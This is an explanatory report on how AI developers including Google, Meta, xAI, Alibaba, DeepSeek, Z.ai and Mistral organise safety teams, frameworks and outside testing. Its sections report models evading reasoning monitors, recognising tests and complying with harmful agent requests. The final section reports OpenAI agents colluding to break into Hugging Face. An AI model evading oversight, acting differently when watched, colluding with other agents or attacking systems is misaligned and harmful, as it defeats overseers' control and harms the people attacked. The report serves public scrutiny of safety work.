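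The label "experimental" would be a weaker excuse for Google today. Version 3.1 of its framework lets it skip a full capability assessment for some low-risk releases, which it defines as small, private releases to particular groups. The public launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have qualified. California's law now also requires a report to accompany a new model, though the framework still sets no deadline for Google to publish one.

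### Reporting on Gemini 4

Google handled Gemini 4 Argon more cautiously. On 30 September 2026, it gave access to a limited group rather than the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google published its safety post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), on 13 October, so the first users may have had the model for up to two weeks before the full documentation appeared.

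The documentation was also far more extensive. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent testing, controls on the model's behaviour and whether it deliberately underperforms in tests. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Mowshowitz welcomed the report's 217 pages but found many of its scores impossible to interpret. He also accused Google of switching between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users.

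According to Mowshowitz, Argon could often defeat monitoring of its written-out reasoning when it had an incentive to, although this hurt its performance on hard tasks. Google's framework gives that kind of monitoring as an example of a safeguard for risky internal uses. Monitoring can still be useful, but Google would need other protections as well. Publishing the finding also gave outsiders something specific to check, which they lacked when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

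Google has since repeated the staged approach with Gemini 4 Carbon. It offered the model to cyber defenders first and highlighted the US government's part in testing it before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

### The lifetime ban on criticism

In October 2026, two former Google DeepMind researchers drew attention to a contract clause that barred them for life from criticising Google. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC on 21 October that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also quit over military work, published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said it contained no exemption for legally protected disclosures and that he had formally raised it in September without result.

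Current employees in Britain then found the clause in their own contracts. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that dozens joined an internal discussion and some invoked Orwell's *1984*. One employee told the Post that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people."

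On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November, a spokesperson said that in new hires' contracts, the clause no longer applied after they left. Existing contracts have not changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns, which don't inform the public.

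Under British law, an employer can't use a contract to block a protected disclosure, meaning information about specified failures such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. This may protect a researcher who reports a concealed test result, but it may not protect one who argues that Google is moving too fast. Anthropic has at least made a public promise on this point. Until Google changes its existing contracts, its researchers have only an executive's word that they can speak freely after they leave, so their silence is poor evidence that they are satisfied with its safety work.

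## Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI, like Google DeepMind, develop their models inside larger companies with other businesses to protect. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023. It merged with his social network X in 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026. Some reports since then call xAI SpaceXAI.

### Meta's safety teams

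Meta builds its most advanced models in a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In its answer to the 2026 survey, as published by the Future of Life Institute, Meta named an "AI Security Team" and a "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team", which could be one group or three. Preparedness means testing for catastrophic abilities, and red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The answer repeats the author line of a safety report word for word, so it may reflect who signed that report more than how Meta organises its staff.

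Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long and covers Muse Spark, the model behind the Meta AI assistant. The two teams tested whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons, break into computer systems or evade monitoring, and how often it lied or flattered users. Five people, the forum post's count for Meta in 2025, seem too few to have done all this, though Meta may have borrowed staff from elsewhere or relied on contractors.

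### Closed teams, job cuts and automated reviews

Meta used to have a separate Responsible AI team, which worked on problems such as unfair treatment of different groups of users. The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken it up and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Meta said it would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Google made a similar move in 2024. The Meta team mostly did not study catastrophic risks, so its closure is little evidence of how many people worked on alignment.

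In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs in Superintelligence Labs. The cuts affected product and infrastructure teams and FAIR, Meta's long-established fundamental research group, but not the new lab that trains Meta's largest models. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Smaller teams may speed up product work, but safety review depends partly on involving more people.

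Meta has also automated some of its risk reviews. NPR, citing internal documents, reported in May 2025 that the company planned to let AI handle up to 90% of the privacy and integrity assessments for its apps. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an immediate decision that lists the risks and the conditions for launch. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still assess new and complex issues. Later that year, it cut jobs in the organisation that ran these reviews.

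Most of the reviews concern features of social media apps and are separate from the tests in Meta's safety framework. But NPR also reported that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. An automated reviewer can apply known rules consistently, but it depends on the product team's description of the product, and the team may not mention a new kind of risk because it doesn't recognise it.

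### The Advanced AI Scaling Framework

Meta's first safety framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, dates from February 2025. In April 2026, the company replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called significantly updated and more rigorous. The new framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. For each area, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could lead to them, drawing on its own staff and, where it thinks appropriate, outside experts.

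The new framework also covers loss of control, but it weakens what Meta promises to do about a dangerous model. The table uses the second framework's definitions and the Future of Life Institute's comparison.

| Risk level | When a model reaches it | First framework | Second framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Its deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
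| Critical | Its continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or its deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

The change at the High level brings Meta close to OpenAI, which also releases High models once safeguards are in place. The change at the Critical level matters more. A model can now be classed as Critical because Meta has no way to deploy it safely, and Meta may still keep developing it. The institute described the old rule as the only hard halt in the first framework.

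Meta also publishes little that would help outsiders check its ratings. For cybersecurity, the framework ties the High rating to scores on a set of test challenges. For loss of control, it describes first checking whether a model has the minimum abilities a scenario requires, then testing it on harder, more realistic tasks. Meta publishes no threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The framework also mentions wider dangers, such as models copying themselves or people losing skills by relying on AI, but does not commit Meta to assessing them.

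One useful addition is a promise to assess the risks of models used internally and to give the authorities a summary where appropriate. Meta told the institute that it had put most of the framework into practice. In its survey, the institute asked companies in that position to say what was still missing and when they would finish it, but Meta's published answer includes neither detail.

### Muse Spark under the new rules

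Muse Spark was an early test of the High rule. Meta judged that, without safeguards, the model probably posed a high chemical and biological risk. The company then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse. In Meta's tests, the deployed system refused 98% of the questions in one hazardous biology set, compared with 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 95% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" and released the model.

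These are good results, and Meta published enough detail for experts to debate them. But the company chose the tests, set the threshold and decided the safeguards were sufficient.

The rating also depended on how people could use the model. On AgentHarm, which tests how models respond to harmful requests when they can use software tools, Muse Spark complied with 26% of the requests, compared with 10% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Opus 4.6. Meta called its agent tests a forward-looking baseline because most of the attacks assumed tools that Meta AI did not yet offer. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* describes a later version, assessed under the same framework, that outside developers can connect to their own tools. This access made a weakness that Meta had treated as a future concern relevant to current use.

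### Who tested Muse Spark

Meta told the Future of Life Institute that eight outside organisations had contributed to its safety testing. Scale AI and HandshakeAI tried to make the model comply with harmful requests, and Irregular tested its hacking ability. Apollo Research looked for deception and signs that the model knew it was being tested. SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI and Frontier Design helped with biological risks, including designing experiments and interpreting results. Some testers had a version without refusal training or filters, which let them see more of what the model could do than the public product would.

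Scale AI's tests may be sound, but they are not independent of Meta by the survey question's standard, which excludes testers with financial or governance ties to the developer. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025, and Wang ran the company before he became Meta's chief AI officer.

Apollo reported that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Meta investigated and found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to launch. Meta also acknowledged that behavioural tests cannot rule out a model capable enough to make its whole set of results look credible. Meta deserves credit for publishing both the finding and this caveat.

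An unnamed outside team also found a few ways around the model's safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. The report is dated 28 April, although Meta announced it on 8 April. If the 28 April version is the first full one, it came out almost as late as Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Open research as a tie to outsiders

The institute identified no Meta programme that mentors outside safety researchers or gives them grants. Meta's bug bounty covers some catastrophic risks, but it pays for results and doesn't support months of research.

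Meta's AI research lab, FAIR, published papers and code for more than a decade, and many of its scientists also held university posts. Outside safety researchers have used the downloadable weights of Meta's Llama models to study how models represent ideas and how easily users can remove safeguards. Meta has arguably helped more safety researchers this way than a small fellowship could, including some who are highly critical of the company.

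One argument against counting this record is that most of the research was not about safety. The institute lists only nine technical safety papers from Meta since 2023. Another is that publishing a paper or a model doesn't create a relationship with the people who use it, so Meta doesn't learn what they need and they get no say in its decisions. The access argument is also weaker since Muse Spark, which Meta released through its own assistant and later an API, not as a download.

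Open research is more a contribution to the field than a tie to safety researchers. Downloadable weights are a partial exception because they give outside researchers access to the models. Meta has also taken methods from universities. Before releasing Muse Spark, it used PropensityBench, a test developed with the University of Maryland that examines how a model behaves under operational pressure, according to UMIACS's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New Multimodal AI Model* (2026). Meta could use the test without funding or consulting the academics involved.

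### Raising concerns at Meta

Meta has enforced a contract against a critic. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote *Careless People*, a memoir about the company. According to the Future of Life Institute, an emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her dispute was not about AI safety research, but a safety researcher who signed a similar agreement would have reason to be careful. The institute found no explicit statement from Meta that such agreements cannot stop people from reporting safety concerns.

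Meta says it is developing a way for staff to report breaches of its AI framework, anonymously if they wish. The reports would go to an internal governance group, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. The last two should understand the technical issues. But the chief AI officer is also responsible for getting models finished, so a report about pressure to launch could reach the person applying that pressure.

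### The criticism of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, days after an earlier version had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X. Researchers at two rival companies objected publicly. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of a published report "reckless". He acknowledged that other developers' practices had problems too, but said they at least tested their models before release and documented what they found.

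Barak and Marks worked for competitors, as Barak pointed out, but their main complaint was easy to check because it concerned whether xAI had published a report.

Dan Hendrycks, xAI's outside safety adviser, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, and began advising xAI when it launched in 2023. An adviser with his expertise can be useful inside a company, but outsiders could not tell what he had recommended or whether xAI had followed his advice.

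xAI published its first model card in August, about six weeks after Grok 4 came out. The criticism may have hastened it, though the company was also overdue with its safety framework.

### xAI's framework from 2025 to 2026

xAI (2025) called its first Risk Management Framework, from February 2025, a draft. It applied only to future models that were not yet in development, and xAI promised an update within three months. The update took about six.

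The August version (xAI, 2025) covered malicious use and loss of control, and included numerical thresholds. Under the loss-of-control threshold, xAI could release a model if it was dishonest in fewer than half of its answers on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and added that xAI had not replied to this criticism. Honesty is somewhat relevant to control, because people can't easily supervise a system that lies to them, but a limit of one half offers very little assurance.

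In December 2025, xAI (2025) replaced its August 2025 framework with a renamed successor, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The Future of Life Institute still based its July 2026 assessment on the August version, so some of its criticism concerned a document no longer in use. One complaint was that the August framework did not connect a breached threshold to a decision about release.

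The June 2026 version addresses that complaint, at least on paper. xAI (2026) promises to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Unlike Anthropic's promise to delay, this one doesn't depend on what competitors do. The document covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and commits xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year.

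However, the section on accepting risks contains no numbers. It refers to risk tiers, safety margins and an overall judgement of the evidence, which leaves xAI a great deal of freedom to decide what counts as acceptable. The new framework adds a clear consequence, which the August 2025 framework lacked, but drops the earlier framework's weak number. xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system already in use if it becomes more dangerous.

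In 2023, xAI became a benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a business to a public purpose as well as profit. It gave up that status in May 2024 but continued to claim it in court as late as May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Departures and Musk's reply

By mid-February 2026, at least three people with safety-related roles had left xAI: Norman Mu, who led a safety team; Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. Mu wrote in a farewell post that his team had produced xAI's first risk framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training. In July 2025, xAI reported that the team had four people. These departures would have nearly emptied a team of that size, but xAI may have hired others since.

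Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced on 10 February that he was leaving. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported that half of the 12 founders had now left. Ba thanked Musk and did not criticise the company. The next day, Musk told staff that xAI would have four main areas: Grok's chatbot and voice products, coding, video, and a software project called Macrohard. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) quotes him as saying "what matters is velocity and acceleration".

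Two former employees gave The Verge a much harsher account. One called safety a "dead org" at xAI. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. They spoke shortly after users had created large numbers of sexual images of real people, including children, with Grok. Both were anonymous and had recently left, but their accounts agree.

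Musk said some of the departures were part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. He responded to criticism about safety by saying it is everyone's job, according to *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Anthropic told Olson something similar but also claimed to have many dedicated safety staff.

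Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit reported in June 2026 that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety while developing Grok. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, before he was due to present to its leaders on the subject, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). These are one side's claims, and the firing he describes took place months before the reorganisation.

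### Does xAI have a safety team?

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute wrote that there was "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. This describes what outsiders could find, and xAI had given them less to go on by not answering that year's survey, after answering both 2025 editions. The people who could have described the safety work may have left by 2026, or the company may have had nothing it wanted to report; the lack of a response doesn't show which. Outsiders had also seen no evidence of dangerous-capability tests on Grok 4 that Hendrycks said had taken place, so a lack of public evidence may not mean that xAI had no meaningful safety team.

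Evidence that xAI has no safety team would have to come from the company or from people who knew it. The two former employees provide some. Musk's four areas add a little, but they are a list of products, which would probably not mention a safety group inside one of them. His remark that safety is everyone's job is closer to an admission, because he could have rebutted the criticism by naming the team or its leader.

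There is good evidence that xAI had a small safety team in 2025 and that the team had lost its leaders by February 2026. The evidence that xAI then stopped having a separate safety team is weaker, and there is almost none about the months since. The June framework describes adversarial testing, safety training and monitoring, which somebody has to carry out if xAI is keeping its promises, but it doesn't indicate how many people do this work.

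xAI's ties to outside safety researchers are also thin. The institute identified no mentoring, grants or deep model access, although SecureBio helped to develop the biology and chemistry questions used under the August 2025 framework.

### How the two companies differ

The main difference is that outsiders can examine more of Meta's safety work than xAI's. Meta names its safety teams and most of its testers, and it published an unflattering result about its own model. Critics can therefore object to a particular test or to Scale AI's inclusion among the testers, whereas critics of xAI first have to ask who does its safety work.

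Meta's commitments are weaker than xAI's. Meta removed a promise to stop development, while xAI's latest framework makes acceptable risk a condition of further development. Meta's record is still more reassuring, because the company has shown how it applied its rules to a real model. xAI could narrow the gap by publishing a similar account for its next version of Grok and naming the people who decided that the risk was acceptable.

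## Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral

Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral are best known for models that anyone can download and run. Z.ai, founded in Beijing in 2019 by researchers from Tsinghua University, develops the GLM models. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops Qwen. DeepSeek is also Chinese, and Mistral is French. All four disclose less about their safety work than Meta does, but outsiders can examine their models much more closely than they can Claude or Gemini.

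### What they disclose about safety staff

Z.ai's Safety Center has "10+" technical employees, who work on jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and what the company calls an online safety controller. This is safeguards work, and Z.ai mentioned no alignment or interpretability research in its survey answer.

Z.ai also told the Future of Life Institute that it logs all internal use of its models, keeps the records for at least 30 days and analyses them for harmful use or unexpected actions by a model. It said it has tested whether it can roll back a released model worldwide within 12 hours, has held a full emergency drill in the past year and keeps a 24-hour duty roster. This is a fair amount of activity for such a small team, and engineers outside the Safety Center probably do some of it. Z.ai picked these answers from a list of options and added no documents, so they are weaker evidence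 than a detailed safety report would be.

Alibaba has safety staff in the Qwen team, who work on the safety of the model, and in a security team that serves the whole company. It does not say how many there are in either. If the security team also protects Alibaba's shops and cloud services, only part of its work concerns AI. Google's shared services present the same difficulty.

DeepSeek has given no figures for its safety staff, though its head of AI governance spoke about ethical guardrails at a conference in September 2025. Reuters reported that year that Beijing had told the company not to talk to the media without approval, so DeepSeek's silence is poor evidence that it has no safety staff. In October 2026, AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, covered DeepSeek's methods against reward hacking by agents. Somebody at the company evidently works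 on the problem, perhaps within the teams that train the models.

Mistral has disclosed nothing about its safety staff. It says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but it has not published the policy.

### The missing frameworks

| Developer | Safety staff disclosed | Seoul commitments | Published framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | "10+" technical staff in one team | Signed | None |
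| Alibaba | Two layers, no numbers | Did not sign | None |
| DeepSeek | A head of AI governance, no numbers | Did not sign | None |
| Mistral | Nothing | Signed | None |

Z.ai and Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025. Neither had done so sixteen months later, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. Alibaba and DeepSeek made no such promise, and just as little is known about what they would do with a dangerous model.

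Chinese companies also have their own voluntary agreement. China Daily reported that 17 companies had made commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. The first commitment is to name a leader responsible for AI safety and security and to set up specialised teams to assess risks. A company can do both without telling the public who the leader is or how many people are on the teams. The Seoul text also includes a commitment to assign roles, responsibilities and resources, but it doesn't mention a named leader or specialised teams.

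It isn't clear whether DeepSeek has signed the current version. The Future of Life Institute lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as signatories of the July 2025 text, but AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. DeepSeek may have signed only in the first round.

Z.ai has taken two steps that are surprising for a company without a safety framework. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight companies signed. In September 2026, AI Safety in China reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Staging matters more for an open-weight developer than for OpenAI or Google because it delays the point at which the company can no longer withdraw the model.

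### Open weights as a tie to researchers

The Future of Life Institute counts open weights as "de facto deep access". Researchers who download the weights can read a model's activations and retrain it, while evaluators of closed models have to negotiate for that access. DeepSeek also publishes intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), which let researchers see when a behaviour first appears.

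*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study of Qwen by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and two colleagues, shows what this makes possible. Researchers already knew that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. The team produced this effect in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They compared the model's activations when it gave bad answers with those when it gave good ones, and extracted the direction that separated the two. When they removed that direction from the activations of other copies of Qwen, including some trained on different harmful data, the bad behaviour largely disappeared.

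Some paid interfaces let customers train a model on their own examples, so the team might have produced the bad behaviour without a download. But these interfaces return only text and sometimes next-word scores, and don't let customers read or change a model's activations while it runs. Without that access, the researchers could have shown that several models misbehaved, but not that the models had gone wrong internally in a similar way. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was a co-author, so Alibaba's downloadable model supported research by a competitor's safety staff, and nobody at Alibaba had to approve the project or the paper.

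### The limits of a download

The study of Qwen used a model downloaded after release, so it could inform Alibaba's next model but not the decision to publish that one. This delay matters more with open weights, because a developer can't fix or remove copies that people have already downloaded, as it could if the model ran only on its own servers.

Making a model downloadable also does not fund researchers' time. The Future of Life Institute identified no grants or mentoring for outside safety researchers at any of the four companies, and the largest models need expensive hardware. A doctoral student with no budget may learn more from $1,000 of API credits than from a model too large to run. The developers have no duty to act on what researchers find, or even to reply, so a download does not create a tie in the ordinary sense, where each side has some claim on the other.

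The access that helps safety researchers also helps people who want to misuse a model. They can train away its refusals, and filters on the developer's servers don't apply when the model runs elsewhere. Chinese experts share this concern. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025 by China's most influential AI standards body, reflects growing worry about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control.

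Governments could also restrict the downloads. China introduced new AI export controls in autumn 2026, though AI Safety in China judged they would not end open-weight releases.

### Chinese law and technical standards

Chinese companies have legal duties that differ markedly from a Western safety framework. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to promptly remove unlawful content, retrain or adjust their models where necessary, and report such content and any misuse by users to the authorities. The national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) has set basic safety requirements for generative AI services since 1 November 2025.

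In April 2026, ten Chinese government bodies issued final measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees to review projects in advance, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. SB 53 requires developers to describe their internal governance but does not require such a committee. The value of the Chinese rule depends on who sits on the committees and whether they can reject a project that managers want.

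The Chinese reporting duty also differs from California's, which covers critical safety incidents such as a death caused by the theft of a model's weights. The Chinese rule is mainly about unlawful content, and the Future of Life Institute notes that it isn't directly tied to catastrophic events. A company could comply with it without testing whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon.

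China's guidance goes further than its binding rules. The Governance Framework 2.0 calls on developers to "strictly prevent loss of control risks" that could threaten humanity's survival. The standards body, TC260, has since set up an AI Safety Working Group, according to AI Safety in China. Version 3.0 of the framework followed in September 2026. The same month, AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had raised concerns about loss of control and biological risks. Companies have good reason to take such signals seriously, but the framework is voluntary.

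The Future of Life Institute gave its graders summaries of the relevant Chinese rules, and one of the seven graders, Yi Zeng, is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Future of Life Institute also concluded that the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflected their regulatory environment. But the index can easily miss work that a company reports only to the government. If Alibaba sends a test result only to a regulator, for example, the result doesn't enter the public record, whereas Anthropic gets credit for the risk reports it publishes.

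### Universities and safety institutes

Much of China's research on severe AI risks takes place outside these companies. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of advanced AI and identified 11 key research groups. Counting only the companies' staff or papers leaves out most of this work.

China also has its own counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called its emergence a pivotal moment for governing advanced AI there. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research organisation, has worked with Concordia AI on a risk management framework of the kind that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek lack. A follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026),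 added experiments on emergent misalignment and on whether models can copy themselves when resources are scarce. It also examined how agents change as they expand their own memory and tools.

State bodies test models too. CAICT, a government-backed research academy, has invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT has also expanded its safety benchmark to cover severe risks.

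It is harder to establish how closely the companies work with these organisations. Z.ai has the clearest link because it grew out of Tsinghua, but that doesn't mean Tsinghua's safety researchers can test GLM before its release. DeepSeek and Alibaba were invited to register for an assessment, but an invitation isn't evidence that either accepted. Testing can also happen without a close relationship. In the United States, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran its own evaluations of the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

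### Mistral's view of extreme risk

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has repeatedly dismissed warnings about extreme risk. In 2026 he told Le Monde that they were often "distraction tactics", and he believes some large companies exaggerate the danger to win regulations that would keep out smaller competitors. In an earlier interview he said the discussion of existential risk was poorly defined and that there was little scientific evidence for its claims, including the claim that language models could help create biological weapons.

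Mensch is right that established companies can benefit from regulation, but their motives don't show whether the danger is real. Developers have since published test results that are relevant to his point about evidence. In April 2026, for example, Meta judged that Muse Spark probably posed a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. Mistral could answer such findings by publishing its own tests.

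Mensch thinks the greatest near-term danger is that AI will have a massive influence on how people think and vote. Google has added harmful manipulation to its framework, an example that other developers with this concern could follow. Mistral has published no threshold for manipulation and no account of what it would do if one of its models became dangerously persuasive.

Mistral has nevertheless signed the EU Code of Practice, which is based on the risks that Mensch plays down. For models above the Act's computing threshold, Mistral must decide whether the systemic risks are acceptable before going ahead with development or release. It must also explain its reasoning to the European AI Office, report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days depending on their severity, and keep its safety records for at least ten years. Mistral may therefore have an unpublished framework that the AI Office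 could assess but outside researchers could not.

### Whether the scorecards underrate them

The best argument that these companies are underrated is about access. Alibaba gives every researcher access that Anthropic reserves for a very limited number of testing partners, and counting safety staff or grants does not capture the value of that access. The Chinese companies also have to satisfy regulators in ways the public rarely sees, and they can draw on an outside research community. Z.ai answered a staffing question that much richer companies avoided.

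The argument about regulators is weaker than it looks. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that officials with authority over AI in both China and the United States often lack the capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Chinese institutions also disagree about priorities. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The Future of Life Institute described leaving a developer's strategy on extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity." This criticism is harsh on Z.ai, given its monitoring and emergency drills, but fairer to Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have not published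 strategies.

These companies deserve more credit for giving researchers access than a list of grants would suggest. They deserve less credit for their preparation for severe harm. Open-weight developers especially need a safety framework because they can't control who uses a model once they publish its weights.

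## Terms on which outsiders work with the companies

Anyone can download and study Alibaba's Qwen without permission, but outsiders need the developer's consent to test an unreleased version of Claude or GPT. That consent comes with conditions on what testers can see and what the public will be told. These conditions drew little attention until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI had to explain how its agents had attacked another company.

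### Ordinary testing before release

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers how outsiders had tested their most capable public model before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta said they had commissioned such tests, and Z.ai said it had not. The institute found no public mention of outside tests at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral, and xAI's documentation for Grok 4.1 did not specify any.

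| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Muse Spark |
| Deepest access | Unreleased version with its full written-out reasoning | Version without refusal training or filters | Version with the relevant filters off | Version without refusal training or filters |
| Longest test | No answer | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | No answer |
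| Query limits | No answer | Raised but capped | Raised but capped | Raised but capped |
| Does the company keep test records? | No answer | Not if the tester objects, where feasible | No | No answer |
| Publication of findings | Tester may publish after company review | Varies; OpenAI must approve pre-release results | Google publishes its own summary | No answer |
| Timing | No answer | After broad internal use | No answer | Before broad internal use |

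Google's testers had more limited access than OpenAI's or Meta's, because Gemini's training could still make it refuse dangerous requests when its filters were off. Google also makes the final decision on what its summary of the testing includes, so readers rely on the company for both the findings and their wording.

Query limits matter most for tests of agents, which need many requests to finish one task. If a cap allows 10,000 requests a day and each attempt at a task takes 200, a tester could make 700 attempts in two weeks, enough to try 70 tasks ten times each. That may be plenty for a standard benchmark, but it leaves few attempts for investigating a strange result.

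A developer that stores a tester's questions could later train a model on them, which would make the test useless. Under the EU Code of Practice, signatories should not store or analyse test runs without the evaluator's express permission. OpenAI says it can't always avoid retaining data for some new models and products. In those cases, testers must accept the retention or lose the work.

OpenAI's answer on timing is the most worrying, because outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many of the company's teams were already using it. Their results could affect the public release but not that first internal use. Launch tests also miss models that a company never plans to sell, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

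### What testers sign

OpenAI has published more about its contracts than the other developers in the survey, including extracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. They need OpenAI's written approval before publishing research, which must be non-commercial and reveal nothing confidential without permission. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work with them, and the terms of the agreement.

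Once a model is public, testers can run new tests on it and publish the results without approval, which partly makes up for the restrictions. But a tester who found a dangerous ability in a version without filters may be unable to reproduce it in the public product, and would still need OpenAI's approval to describe the original finding.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in fees or free use of its models, and says payment never depends on the results. It told the institute that METR and the British and American government institutes have no financial ties to it. Google DeepMind also pays testers and says it checks their independence.

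Outside testers usually examine the model itself and less often check whether the developer's own tests were sound. The institute found no mention of such a review in the documentation for nine models, one from each company. OpenAI did arrange something similar for gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in 2025. It had retrained the model to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it, and outside reviewers recommended improvements to the method. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others.

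### Six days in OpenAI's offices

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep isolated from one another worked together to break into Hugging Face. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, who joined as a METR contractor.

The agreement limited the three to seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. The three could therefore explain what the agents had done, but not judge whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

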